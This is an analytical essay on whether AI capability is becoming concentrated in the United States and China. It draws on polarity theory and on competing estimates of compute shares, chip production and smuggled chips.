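# Evidence for and against an emerging US–China bipolarity in AI

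## What polarity means and how it could be measured in AI

In international relations, bipolarity is a condition in which two states are far more powerful than all the others. The term is most closely associated with the Cold War, when those two states were the United States and the Soviet Union. Many analysts now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that the ability to build and run the most advanced AI systems is becoming concentrated in the United States and China, and that everyone else will have to depend on one or the other. Other analysts think that the United States is the only dominant power, that capability is spreading to a wider group of states, or that the companies building AI matter more than their governments.

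Some of this disagreement is about chips, models and money, but much of it is about what "bipolar" means. People may use the word to mean that two states are ahead of the rest or that the world has split into two camps, and those claims need different evidence.

### Two powers and two camps

A pole is a state whose capabilities put it in the top rank, clearly above every state outside that rank. Polarity is the number of poles. A system with one pole is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with three or more multipolar. Polarisation is the degree to which the remaining states group themselves around the poles. In *Bipolarity and Bipolarization in the Cold War Era*, Rapkin, Thompson and Christopherson (1979) stressed this distinction because they found scholars confused about both terms. They built separate indicators for each and applied them to the years from 1948 to 1973. Military power stayed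 bipolar throughout, but the grouping of other states around Washington and Moscow fell from high to moderate to low. By these indexes, there was no bipolarisation at all by 1972.

Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), made the same distinction, using the terms "power" bipolarity and "cluster" bipolarity, and showed that Europe after 1919 had passed through all four combinations of having or lacking each. Between the wars it had several great powers and no fixed camps. During the Second World War it still had several great powers, since Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each needed the others, but nearly all the important states fought in one of two coalitions. In the early 1950s there were two superpowers with two tight camps. By the early 1970s the superpowers remained but the camps had loosened, more visibly in trade than in alliances.

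Wayman also measured both power and camps. One measure of power was the top two powers' share of all great-power capabilities. For camps, Wayman counted each group of mutually allied great powers as one pole and each unallied power as another, then divided by the number of great powers, so five powers of which three were allied would score three-fifths. Between 1815 and 1965 the two measures had essentially no correlation (0.01). That result covers only great powers and formal alliances, and it doesn't prove that power and camps never influence each other. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, whom Wayman discusses, held that two dominant powers tend to draw lesser ones into camps, and Rapkin and colleagues found that the concentration of power and the division into camps moved together during the Cold War. Wayman suggests the findings could be reconciled if dominant powers draw others into camps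 only when power is extremely concentrated, as it was in the late 1940s. If so, a sufficiently lopsided distribution of AI capability could itself produce blocs.

Anyone who fears or welcomes bipolarity needs to specify whether they mean two dominant powers or two opposing alliance blocs, because the two may have opposite effects on war. In Wayman's data, three-quarters of the great-power wars that broke out when power was multipolar were large, compared with a quarter of those that broke out when it was bipolar. But when alliances became more sharply divided into two blocs, more war tended to follow, at least in the twentieth century. The sample is small, and Wayman calls the analysis preliminary.

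The terms "tight" and "loose" come from the political scientist Morton Kaplan, whose 1957 book *System and Process in International Politics* set out six abstract models of how states might arrange themselves. Two are bipolar. The other four are a balance of power among roughly equal states, a world body strong enough to prevent war, a single world state, and a "unit veto" system in which any state, however small, can destroy any other. In the loose bipolar system, two major blocs face each other, uncommitted states stand on the margin, and a universal organisation such as the United Nations plays a limited part. In the tight one, the neutrals disappear and little remains except the two blocs, as the economist Kenneth Boulding explained in *Theoretical systems and political realities* (1958), his review of Kaplan's book. Boulding likened the loose system to an oligopoly, a market with a few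 large sellers, and the tight one to a duopoly, a market with two. The comparison applies fairly well to AI, since a government buying chips or models wants to know how many sellers there are.

Kaplan (1961) repeated in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics* that his models match reality only at a high level of abstraction. Wayman objected that such ideal types lump the distribution of power together with the pattern of friendship and hostility. Kaplan's terms "tight" and "loose" avoid this problem if they describe only how states divide into camps. Tight bipolarity then means two poles with nearly all other states in one bloc or the other. Loose bipolarity means two poles with many states uncommitted, dealing with both, or acting through bodies that neither pole controls. A state hedges when it keeps ties with both poles to avoid depending on either.

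### What there is to count in AI

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training process adjusts until the model performs well. Training the largest models takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, and answering users' requests afterwards takes more chips still. Engineers call the chips' processing power compute. Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of a single H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip that does twice as many calculations per second counts as two. This lets analysts add Chinese and American chips together, but it ignores differences in memory, networking and software that matter a great deal.

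A count of chips by country also has to assign each chip to a country. For example, a chip in Malaysia may sit in a data centre owned by an American company and do work for a Chinese client. It would count towards Malaysia by location, the United States by ownership and China by use.

A frontier model is one whose capability is at or near the highest that any model has reached at the time. Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone with enough compute can run and adapt these open-weight models. Developers can also copy some of a stronger model's ability by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. A high test score therefore doesn't always show what a model's developer could have achieved without using other developers' models.

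Governments intervene most directly through export controls, which limit the sale of listed goods abroad. The most important here are American and cover AI chips and the tools for making them. They have an effect because the supply chain contains chokepoints, steps controlled by so few suppliers that they could halt the rest of the chain.

### Two questions and five hypotheses

The claim that AI is bipolar raises two questions. The first is whether two states hold most of the capability and, if so, how equally it is divided between them. The second is how closely other states are tied to those two.

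*Bipolarity is Back*, by the political analyst Cliff Kupchan (2022), offers a usable test of bipolarity: the two leading powers must be broadly peers, and a substantial gap must separate them from the rest. Broad peers can still differ widely in economic output. Kupchan points out that in 1970, in the middle of a period commonly called bipolar, Soviet output was roughly 40 per cent of American output.

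Equal bipolarity is the strictest hypothesis. It predicts that the United States and China will be close on most measures and trade the lead, while the third-ranked state trails far behind on nearly all of them.

In asymmetric bipolarity, the two poles can differ in size or lead in different parts of the field. One pole should have a lasting lead on some important measures, with the other close or ahead elsewhere, and the weaker pole should still be far ahead of whoever comes third. Kupchan's figures for military budgets fit this pattern. In 2020 China spent 32 per cent as much as the United States, and India, third in Kupchan's ranking, spent 29 per cent as much as China.

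If the United States is the only pole, China's AI strength should be closer to that of other countries than to that of the United States, or it should be likely to fade without American chips, foreign chipmaking tools and American models to distil from. Global reach matters as well as size. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* argues that the international system is still unipolar because the United States has military primacy across the globe, and asks whether China's rise is too regional to change that. The equivalent in AI would be a China that can serve its own market and few others.

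Multipolarity requires at least one more country roughly in the league of the United States and China (Brooks and Wohlforth, *The Myth of Multipolarity*, 2023). Brooks and Wohlforth define power as resources rather than the ability to get one's way, so a superpower's failures abroad do not by themselves make the world multipolar. In AI, the multipolarity hypothesis predicts that some third state trains its own frontier models on compute it controls. Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper, in the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), cite political scientist Randall Schweller's rule that a top-rank state needs a complete portfolio of capabilities. By that rule, a country that holds a chokepoint and little else is a middle power, a state with real capabilities that falls short of being a pole, however much leverage the chokepoint gives it.

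A system led by companies differs from the other alternatives to bipolarity because it changes what counts as a pole. The hypothesis is that a definition admitting only states leaves out the actors who make the decisions. An earlier form of this idea is Richard Haass's "nonpolar" world, which *The Perils of Polarity* (2019) summarises as one where power resides in many non-state actors as well as in states. The hypothesis predicts that when an AI company and its home government want different things, the company often prevails. It also predicts that foreign governments bargain directly with the AI developers and the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, and that those companies decide who gets what. National totals can neither confirm nor refute these predictions, since the same chips are in the same countries either way, so the only way to test them is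 to examine the record of actual conflicts between companies and states.

Under tight bipolarity, most countries would buy their chips, cloud services and models from one side, shun the other, and support their chosen side's export controls. Under loose bipolarity, countries would hedge by buying from both, and organisations outside either pole's control would play some role. A supplier can cut off access to a rented data centre, but a country that has downloaded an open-weight model keeps it whatever the developer's government later decides. Counting downloads and cloud contracts as the same kind of tie would therefore overstate how dependent downloads make a country on either side.

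Measures of polarity also depend on how much weight each country gets. By Wayman's index, which covers only great powers, the 1950s had the most bipolar alliances since the Napoleonic Wars. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita counted clusters among all states and found the same decade to be among the four most multipolar. Wayman objected that this count gave a cluster made up of Finland and Mongolia as much weight as NATO. A map of AI allegiances that weighted every country equally would have the same problem.

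### Why a combined share is not enough

The figure most often cited as evidence of bipolarity in AI is the combined US and Chinese share of something, usually compute or leading models. Scholars of polarity have also used combined shares. According to the Stimson Center paper, some studies call a system unipolar when one state holds half of all power resources, bipolar when two jointly hold half, and multipolar when it takes three or more. Wayman also set the threshold for the top two at 50 per cent, but of the great powers' total rather than the world's. However, if one state holds half of the total by itself, the top two meet the threshold no matter how small the second state's share is. The invented figures below show how much information a sum can leave out.

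| Shares of first, second, third and all other states (%) | Top two together | Second relative to first | Third relative to second | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 43, 3, 9 | 88% | 96% | 7% | Equal bipolarity |
| 62, 26, 3, 9 | 88% | 42% | 12% | Asymmetric bipolarity |
| 84, 4, 3, 9 | 88% | 5% | 75% | Unipolarity |
| 32, 28, 26, 14 | 60% | 88% | 93% | Multipolarity |

In three of the four cases, the top two states have a combined share of 88 per cent, but the cases differ in almost every other respect. The two ratios in the middle columns distinguish them and correspond to the two halves of Kupchan's test. A combined share of 88 per cent leaves at most 12 per cent for the third state, which counts against multipolarity in that one resource. It does not show who controls the resource within each country or how the remaining states behave. In the last case, the top two states' combined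 share exceeds 50 per cent even though the top three states are nearly equal.

Comparing capabilities by ratio requires a common unit. Kaplan complained in 1961 that international politics has no such unit for adding up capabilities, whereas economics has money. AI has a rough unit for chips, but none that measures chips, researchers and export licences on the same scale.

The number of poles can depend on which measures are used. Ashford and Cooper charted seven measures of national power and saw "unbalanced multipolarity", meaning two pre-eminent states with a second tier that still matters. In *It Is a Bipolar World Whether Folks Like It or Not* (2023), Drezner set aside three of the same charts as outliers and saw two poles. One of the three was output per person, which suggested many poles. Another multiplied total output by output per person and suggested only one. The third, a composite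 index of national capabilities, had China overtaking the United States as early as 1990. On the other four measures, the United States and China stood well above everybody else. The exclusions are defensible (output per person, for example, measures how rich people are, which is a poor guide to a state's power), but discarding measures after seeing their results makes it easier to reach a preferred conclusion. The same risk applies to AI, where there are many measures to choose from.

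## The case for one pole, two poles or many

Most people who argue about polarity in AI roughly agree that the United States is first, China is second, and everyone else is far behind. They disagree about whether a lead in AI grows or shrinks over time, and about how far behind a country can be and still count as a pole. Data could eventually settle the first question. The second depends partly on how one defines a pole, though history offers some guidance.

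### Two poles

Adam Segal called the AI world "currently bipolar" in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In 2024 the United States had forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three, and in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China 15 per cent. These figures are for single points in time and are already old by the standards of the field. Segal thinks the ranking might last, because middle powers will never catch up if models keep needing huge amounts of energy, compute and capital and if AI systems can speed up the development of their successors.

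Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, describe how the gap would widen. Compute lets a country's companies train better models, better models attract users, users bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. Countries outside this loop fall further behind with each cycle. They can't stockpile AI as they might oil or weapons, because every query to a frontier system runs on infrastructure that somebody else controls. Even a foreign model running in a domestic data centre soon becomes outdated without updates from its developer. Winter-Levy and Leicht conclude that countries such as France, India and the United Kingdom risk "technological vassalage". They can ally with one side, play the two sides against each other, or try to reach the frontier themselves, though none yet has the energy, compute and talent to do so.

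The article opens with combined shares, which are consistent with either one pole or two: the two countries employ 70 per cent of top machine-learning researchers and command 90 per cent of computing power. The loop explains why France would fall behind the United States, but it implies that China would too, since China also has far less compute than the United States. Something else must keep China close, possibly imitation. Winter-Levy and Leicht leave open whether "fast following" will continue to let countries trail the frontier by a year or so. But if imitation keeps China close, other countries can imitate as well.

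The argument for exactly two poles requires a barrier to entry that China can overcome but France cannot. This is quite possible, since China has engineers, electricity and a home market on a scale that no middle power can match. A steadily growing Chinese lag would instead point to one pole, and a third country whose developers stayed within a year of the frontier, using compute they controlled, would point to several.

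Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that the AI competition consists of several races rather than one. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) divides it into domains, including frontier models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. Kahl and Mitre had earlier counted at least five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. Kahl's central premise is that an edge in one domain doesn't automatically bring an edge in another. The United States could keep its lead in the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread slightly weaker, cheaper technology around the world and build it into machines. Kahl calls this result an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" and thinks American policy has made it more likely. In December 2025 President Trump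 announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers.

Kahl's case for asymmetric bipolarity assumes that the domains are independent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI developer, also divides the competition into several fronts but ranks model intelligence first, on the grounds that better models drive adoption and speed up research on chips and other technologies. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. If Kahl is right, China should be able to lead in exports or industrial use even while its models trail. If the United States instead pulls ahead in models and then in every other domain, asymmetric bipolarity will give way to a single pole.

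### How weak a pole can be

Scholars of general national power have long pointed out that poles can be much weaker than the leading state, so China's small share of the world's compute may not rule it out as a pole. Joshua Shifrinson made this argument against Brooks and Wohlforth in a 2023 exchange in Foreign Affairs. Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union never came close to matching the strongest state of their time, but they counted as poles because they could influence the leading states' calculations in peacetime and make a good showing in war.

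The political scientist Jennifer Lind quantified this threshold in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024). Lind used a list of the great powers between 1820 and 1990 on which historians and political scientists largely agree. For each decade, Lind divided each great power's output, and separately its military strength, by that of the leading state, which was Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after that. Lind then took the middle half of the resulting ratios as the normal range for a great power.

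Lind also checked whether each measure distinguished great powers from other states. GDP did, and so did GDP multiplied by GDP per person, which reflects both size and wealth. GDP per person alone did not, because many rich countries have never been great powers, and the Soviet Union was a great power even though its GDP per person never exceeded 37 per cent of the American level.

| Measure, as % of the leading state | Normal range for great powers | Median | Soviet Union at its peak | China in 2023 |
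|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45 | 27 | 44 | 130 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 8–28 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 100 | 32 |

The 130 per cent figure is adjusted for lower Chinese prices. At market exchange rates, China's economy is still smaller than America's. Even so, China is within or above the normal range on every row, and it is ahead of the Soviet Union on all but military spending. The Soviets spent as much as 14 per cent of their output on the military, while China spends about 2 per cent.

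No other country passes both the economic and the military tests. Germany and Japan are rich enough, but they spend only 7 and 5 per cent as much as the United States on their armed forces. Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, concludes that a state can be a dangerous rival even when it is far behind, so whether China will catch up is the wrong question. This standard is much lower than Kupchan's, which requires the two poles to be broad peers.

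Lind's study concerns general power, and by its measures China would be a pole even if Chinese AI were mediocre. The study does suggest that a country with a fifth of the leader's resources could still be a pole in AI. But its numerical thresholds don't carry over, because Lind could calibrate them using scholars' agreement on who the great powers were over 170 years, and nobody has a comparable list for AI. If we applied the bottom of the GDP range, 17 per cent, to compute anyway, China would pass on Segal's figures, which put it at 20 per cent of the American total. It would fail on Kahl's, which give American companies roughly 70 per cent of global AI compute and Chinese companies around ten, a ratio of 14 per cent.

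Many people also expect AI leads to widen in a way that economic leads often don't. A country with a quarter of the leader's output won't necessarily slip to a fifth, and poorer countries often grow faster than rich ones, as China did for forty years. But if the loop of compute, users and revenue works as Winter-Levy and Leicht describe, a country with a fifth of the leader's compute may soon have a tenth. Clearing a threshold today would then be weak evidence of where that country will be in five years.

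But weaker powers have often made up for having fewer resources by concentrating them. The Soviet Union built world-class nuclear and space technology while its citizens went without ordinary consumer goods. A country short of chips could likewise use more of them to train one frontier model and fewer to serve customers. This suggests that a country's share of chips, or of anything else, shouldn't be the threshold for counting as a pole in AI. Lind quotes John Mearsheimer's standard that a great power must be able to put up a serious fight against the strongest state. The nearest equivalent for AI is whether China can field systems good enough that the United States has to plan around them.

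### One pole

People who expect a single pole accept that China is fairly close today but doubt that it can stay close. Dario Amodei made the clearest version of this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He reasoned that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have those chips. Chinese chips would not be competitive any time soon, he argued, so China could get enough only if export controls failed. He predicted a bipolar world if China got the chips and a unipolar one, at least for a while, if it didn't. Because AI can help to build better AI, he added, a temporary lead might become lasting.

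Anthropic, which Amodei runs, develops the part about lasting leads in a May 2026 paper. More compute lets a developer run more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and the resulting models take over more of the research. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models.

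Anthropic competes with those developers and would benefit from the policies it recommends. Its better evidence comes from executives at leading Chinese AI companies, who also name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint and worry that it will leave them further behind.

But China's large deficit in compute had not produced a large deficit in capability when Anthropic wrote. Anthropic put American systems "at least several months ahead", a small lead given the size of the American advantage in chips. It attributes China's closeness to talent, gaps in the export controls and distillation. That may be right, but it makes the argument hard to test with a single comparison, because Chinese models would get similar scores whether China was strong in its own right or good at copying.

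Trends are more informative. If the US–China gap in compute keeps widening and Chinese models stay the same distance behind American ones, then either compute matters less than Anthropic thinks or copying is a lasting substitute for it. Either would weaken the prediction that the American lead will grow, although it would be hard to call China an independent pole if it had to copy American models to keep up. If Chinese models fall further behind as the compute gap widens, the description of China as a follower will look correct.

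The argument also assumes that Washington will keep the export controls in place. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes the controls as the Biden administration's high-stakes bet that American leverage could hold China back, and judges that the consensus behind the bet is crumbling. An American president's decision to sell China some H200s, which are good chips, supports that judgement. The decision came after Amodei said a unipolar world depended on China not getting millions of chips, and it makes that condition less likely to hold.

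It is also unclear whether the single pole would be the United States alone or a coalition. Amodei writes of "the US and its allies", and Anthropic partly credits companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands for the lead in chips. If the United States can't make the most advanced chips without them, those countries may be more powerful than they appear in a ranking of AI models.

### Many poles

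In a 2023 Stimson Center paper on power in general, Ashford and Cooper make the case for "unbalanced multipolarity". Their premise is that power is spreading from the two leading states to capable middle powers such as Japan, Germany, India, Turkey, France and the United Kingdom. They cite the analyst Mark Leonard's figures on output and defence spending. By his figures, the American and communist camps together produced 88 per cent of the world's output in 1950, and the same groups of countries now produce 57 per cent. Non-aligned countries' share of world defence spending was still about 1 per cent in the 1960s and is now 15 per cent.

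These figures show that much more of the world's wealth now lies outside the old camps, but not that any one country there has become a pole. They are evidence of looser polarisation, in the sense used earlier, and fit loose bipolarity just as well as multipolarity. Lind grants that middle powers roughly doubled their share of world output between 1990 and 2022, from 15 to 30 per cent, but argues that none of them has crossed the threshold for being a pole. Drezner adds that the leaders who announce a multipolar world, including those of India, France, Brazil and Russia, have an interest in doing so because it makes their countries seem more influential than they are.

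Ashford and Cooper's argument is weakest when applied to AI, because a large economy doesn't give a country frontier models. Japan and Germany have two of the world's largest economies, but nobody ranks either with the United States or China as an AI developer. Ashford and Cooper's policy argument applies better to AI. They write that Washington can't choose the number of poles, but it can either encourage its allies to build up their own strength or keep them dependent. An American government convinced that AI is bipolar might discourage allied efforts that could create more poles.

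In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, published by the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, Siyi Liu (2026) argues that power in AI is decentralised. Liu objects to measuring influence by economic scale or military spending. AI depends on a long supply chain that runs from energy and raw materials through chips and data centres to capital and talent, and different countries control different parts of it. No country, not even the two largest, can supply itself with everything. China is the top provider of raw silicon, but by Liu's account Germany and South Korea purified about 69 per cent of the silicon China used. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and withholding them could stop a country from making such chips. Liu concludes that countries with complementary strengths can gain bargaining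 power by forming small coalitions.

The United States and China clearly depend on other countries, but it is less clear that this dependence creates many poles. Under Schweller's complete-portfolio rule, the Netherlands is still a middle power, and a coalition is a pole only if its members can act together under pressure.

This kind of leverage can also run out. Liu recounts how Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. Winter-Levy and Leicht explain that ASML's position is stronger because the United States can't quickly reproduce the company's machines, and chipmakers need continuing access to its expertise as well as the machines. By contrast, a country that sells its training data may lose its influence once the data is sold.

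If the countries that host chokepoints usually did what Washington or Beijing asked in actual disputes, that could count against Liu's argument. A case in which one of them successfully refused a demand from either government would support it.

### Companies as poles

The political analyst Ian Bremmer has argued since 2021 that counting only states leaves out some of the most powerful actors. *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, his summary of a longer essay in Foreign Affairs, starts from the premise that a few companies built digital space, write its rules and control its infrastructure. In his view, economic, political and military life is moving into that space, where governments have limited power, so the companies hold a form of sovereignty there and compete with states for influence. He calls this order "technopolar". One of his examples is that Facebook and Twitter removed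 President Trump on their own initiative after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Bremmer revisited the idea in 2025 in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, adding a wartime example. Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept Ukraine online in 2022 with its Starlink satellites. Musk then refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian naval forces, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Bremmer thinks AI strengthens tech companies further, because only a few of them have the data, compute and talent to build advanced systems.

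Stephen Walt (2021), in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order*, replied that states would probably still prevail over technology companies, and that the number of states has grown since 1945 because people want the security and autonomy of self-government. Bremmer had already accepted much of this argument. Companies exist because states' laws create them, and their servers, data centres, money and staff are all on some government's territory.

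Governments have more ways to obstruct a frontier AI developer than a social media company, because the developer needs buildings full of restricted chips and a great deal of electricity. States have also tried to take back some of the companies' power. *Digital disintegration*, an academic article, attributes the growth of "techno-blocs", coalitions that coordinate control over key AI inputs and exclude outsiders, to governments' unease about how few companies control those inputs. If that is right, the companies' strength could divide the world more sharply along national lines.

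By 2025 Bremmer himself was describing two poles. In his account, a handful of technology companies and their leaders hold extraordinary power in the United States, while China's companies serve the Communist Party. This leaves open who controls the American pole.

Segal agrees that the party is in command in China, but sees no settled balance between companies and government in the United States. In late 2025 and early 2026, for example, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, apparently to punish it and intimidate other technology firms. At the same time, American forces were using Anthropic's Claude model to support operations in Iran.

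## Counts of chips and data centres

The arguments for one pole and for two both depend partly on how much compute China has. Published estimates of its share of the world total range from about 5 to 39 per cent, and much of that spread arises because analysts count different things. They can add up known AI data centres, work out which companies own the chips, track chips through customs, or compare the biggest sites. The research group Epoch AI has done all four, which makes the results easier to compare but also means that one mistake in its data could affect several of the results.

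### Four ways of counting

The oldest of the four is a census of AI clusters, which are groups of chips wired together to work on the same job. Each entry gives the type and number of chips, the owner, the location and the researchers' level of certainty. Segal's shares for May 2025, 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, match this census. Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in conventional supercomputing, had only marginal roles.

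A census can include only clusters that someone has announced or discovered. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same group's data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage was limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. American companies also keep some clusters private, so the census may understate both countries' totals.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) starts from sales instead. It estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had supplied, then divides them among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total, and their share had been falling. Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according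 to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's compute and nearly five times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

The ownership count leaves out chips smuggled into China and foreign capacity that Chinese companies rent. It also covers only one Chinese chip designer, Huawei. Chip owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent almost all their compute from hyperscalers and other cloud companies. The concentration of ownership in five firms fits the hypothesis that companies are the real poles but can't confirm it.

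In October 2026 Epoch AI published a third count, which uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where chips are. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes for itself. The American figure is almost the same as the hyperscalers' 71 per cent, but this is a coincidence, because the hyperscalers' figure includes chips they own abroad and leaves out chips that other American companies own at home.

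China's share is about twice as high by location as by ownership. Smuggling probably explains part of the difference, because a server that enters China in breach of American law can still appear in Chinese import records. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. But a count by location misses the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

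The fourth method compares single sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. AI servers give off much more heat than ordinary ones, so Cottier and Bye could estimate roughly how much AI equipment a building can hold from the type, size and number of its cooling units. They left out one zone of the campus because it had too little cooling. They found four buildings that could together support 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and judged that three were already running. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened.

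This gave 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, the top of which is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye looked at other large Chinese sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their comparison helps show how much compute a developer can gather in one place for a very large training run, but it is a poor guide to national totals, since a country could have dozens of medium-sized sites and no giant one.

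### Where the 90 per cent comes from

Winter-Levy and Leicht's figure of 90 per cent for the United States and China together probably comes from the May 2025 census, where the two countries' shares add up to that number. The newer figures are lower, at 82 per cent by location and at least 79 per cent by ownership. The ownership figure combines the 76 per cent held by the five hyperscalers and China with the roughly 3 per cent that the American developer xAI held at the end of 2025, and it excludes America's smaller cloud companies.

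The 90 and 82 per cent figures come from different methods, so the drop doesn't mean that other countries gained eight points in eighteen months. Still, the rest of the world has more compute than the slogan implies. Its 18 per cent is nearly twice China's share, although it is spread across many countries and foreign companies own some of the data centres.

The ratio between the United States and China has changed more than their combined share. The United States led by five to one in the census. It now leads by about seven to one when counted by location and closer to fifteen to one when counted by ownership.

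One could try to count poles with the "effective number", a formula political scientists often use to count parties. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, so two equal parties give 2 and four give 4. Because the shares are squared, small ones hardly affect the result.

Suppose that the United States has 72 per cent of compute, China has 10 per cent, and eighteen other countries have 1 per cent each. The squared shares add up to 0.5302 (0.5184 + 0.0100 + 0.0018). One divided by that sum gives an effective number of about 1.89, which would suggest two poles. If China's 10 per cent passed to ten more countries with 1 per cent each, the sum would fall to 0.5212 and the effective number would rise slightly, to 1.92, even though only the United States would still be a major holder.

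| Shares (%) | Effective number | Top two together | First relative to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72, 10, then eighteen countries with 1 each | 1.89 | 82% | 7 to 1 |
| 72, then twenty-eight countries with 1 each | 1.92 | 73% | 72 to 1 |
| 72, 28 | 1.68 | 100% | 2.6 to 1 |

When the leader has 72 per cent, its squared share dominates the calculation, so the effective number must fall between 1.68 and 1.93 however the other 28 per cent is divided. The highest values occur when the leader has no rival, so an effective number of 1.9 is not evidence that China is a second pole. The last two columns do distinguish the cases, but a joint share of 82 per cent and a ratio of seven to one fit either asymmetric bipolarity or a single pole. Choosing between those depends on how much a country can do with a seventh of the leader's compute.

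### How China can come first

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, has instead put China ahead, with 39 per cent of computing power to 31 per cent for the United States. The gap between 10 and 39 per cent for China is too large to be explained by a few undiscovered data centres, so CAICT is presumably measuring something different.

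The choice of unit alone can greatly change how the US and China compare. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) measures the power capacity of data centres of all kinds, building by building. Epoch AI compared the number of chips that Huawei and Nvidia will produce in 2026, and then the compute those chips will provide.

| What is counted | China or Huawei | United States or Nvidia | Chinese figure relative to American |
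|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power, all uses | over 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | 43% |
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| Compute of those chips | 0.88 million H100-equivalents | 23 million H100-equivalents | 4% |

Counting megawatts or chips gives a slow processor about the same weight as a fast one, which overstates the relative computing power of the country with slower processors. Even so, China is not ahead in any of these rows. To put China ahead, a count would probably also have to include ordinary servers, older chips or half-empty public computing centres, or exclude chips that American companies such as Google design for themselves. CAICT's figure could reflect some combination of these choices.

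Outsiders can't easily check China's data-centre capacity. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates differ by a factor of 15, and that several of the largest data-centre landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. But a count that weights chips by their speed is a better guide to who can train and run frontier models, and the United States is far ahead in every such count cited here.

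### Smuggled and rented chips

The ownership count misses two groups of chips that could raise China's share. The first is chips that reached China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number from both ends of the trade.

On the export side, the researchers collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 alleging the diversion of a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They raised this figure because they assumed that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and lowered it because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each one handles, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000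 by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the smuggling estimate. Nobody knows how much chip smuggling goes unnoticed, so the researchers drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They considered rates from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. For a given number of known cases, a 10 per cent rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 per cent rate.

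A single disputed case also makes up about two-fifths of the alleged total. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, had imported at least 136,000 of them by November 2025, and Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of them when it audited the company. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

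Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents by extending an earlier calculation from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Epoch drew on the same calculation for its estimate of the grey market.

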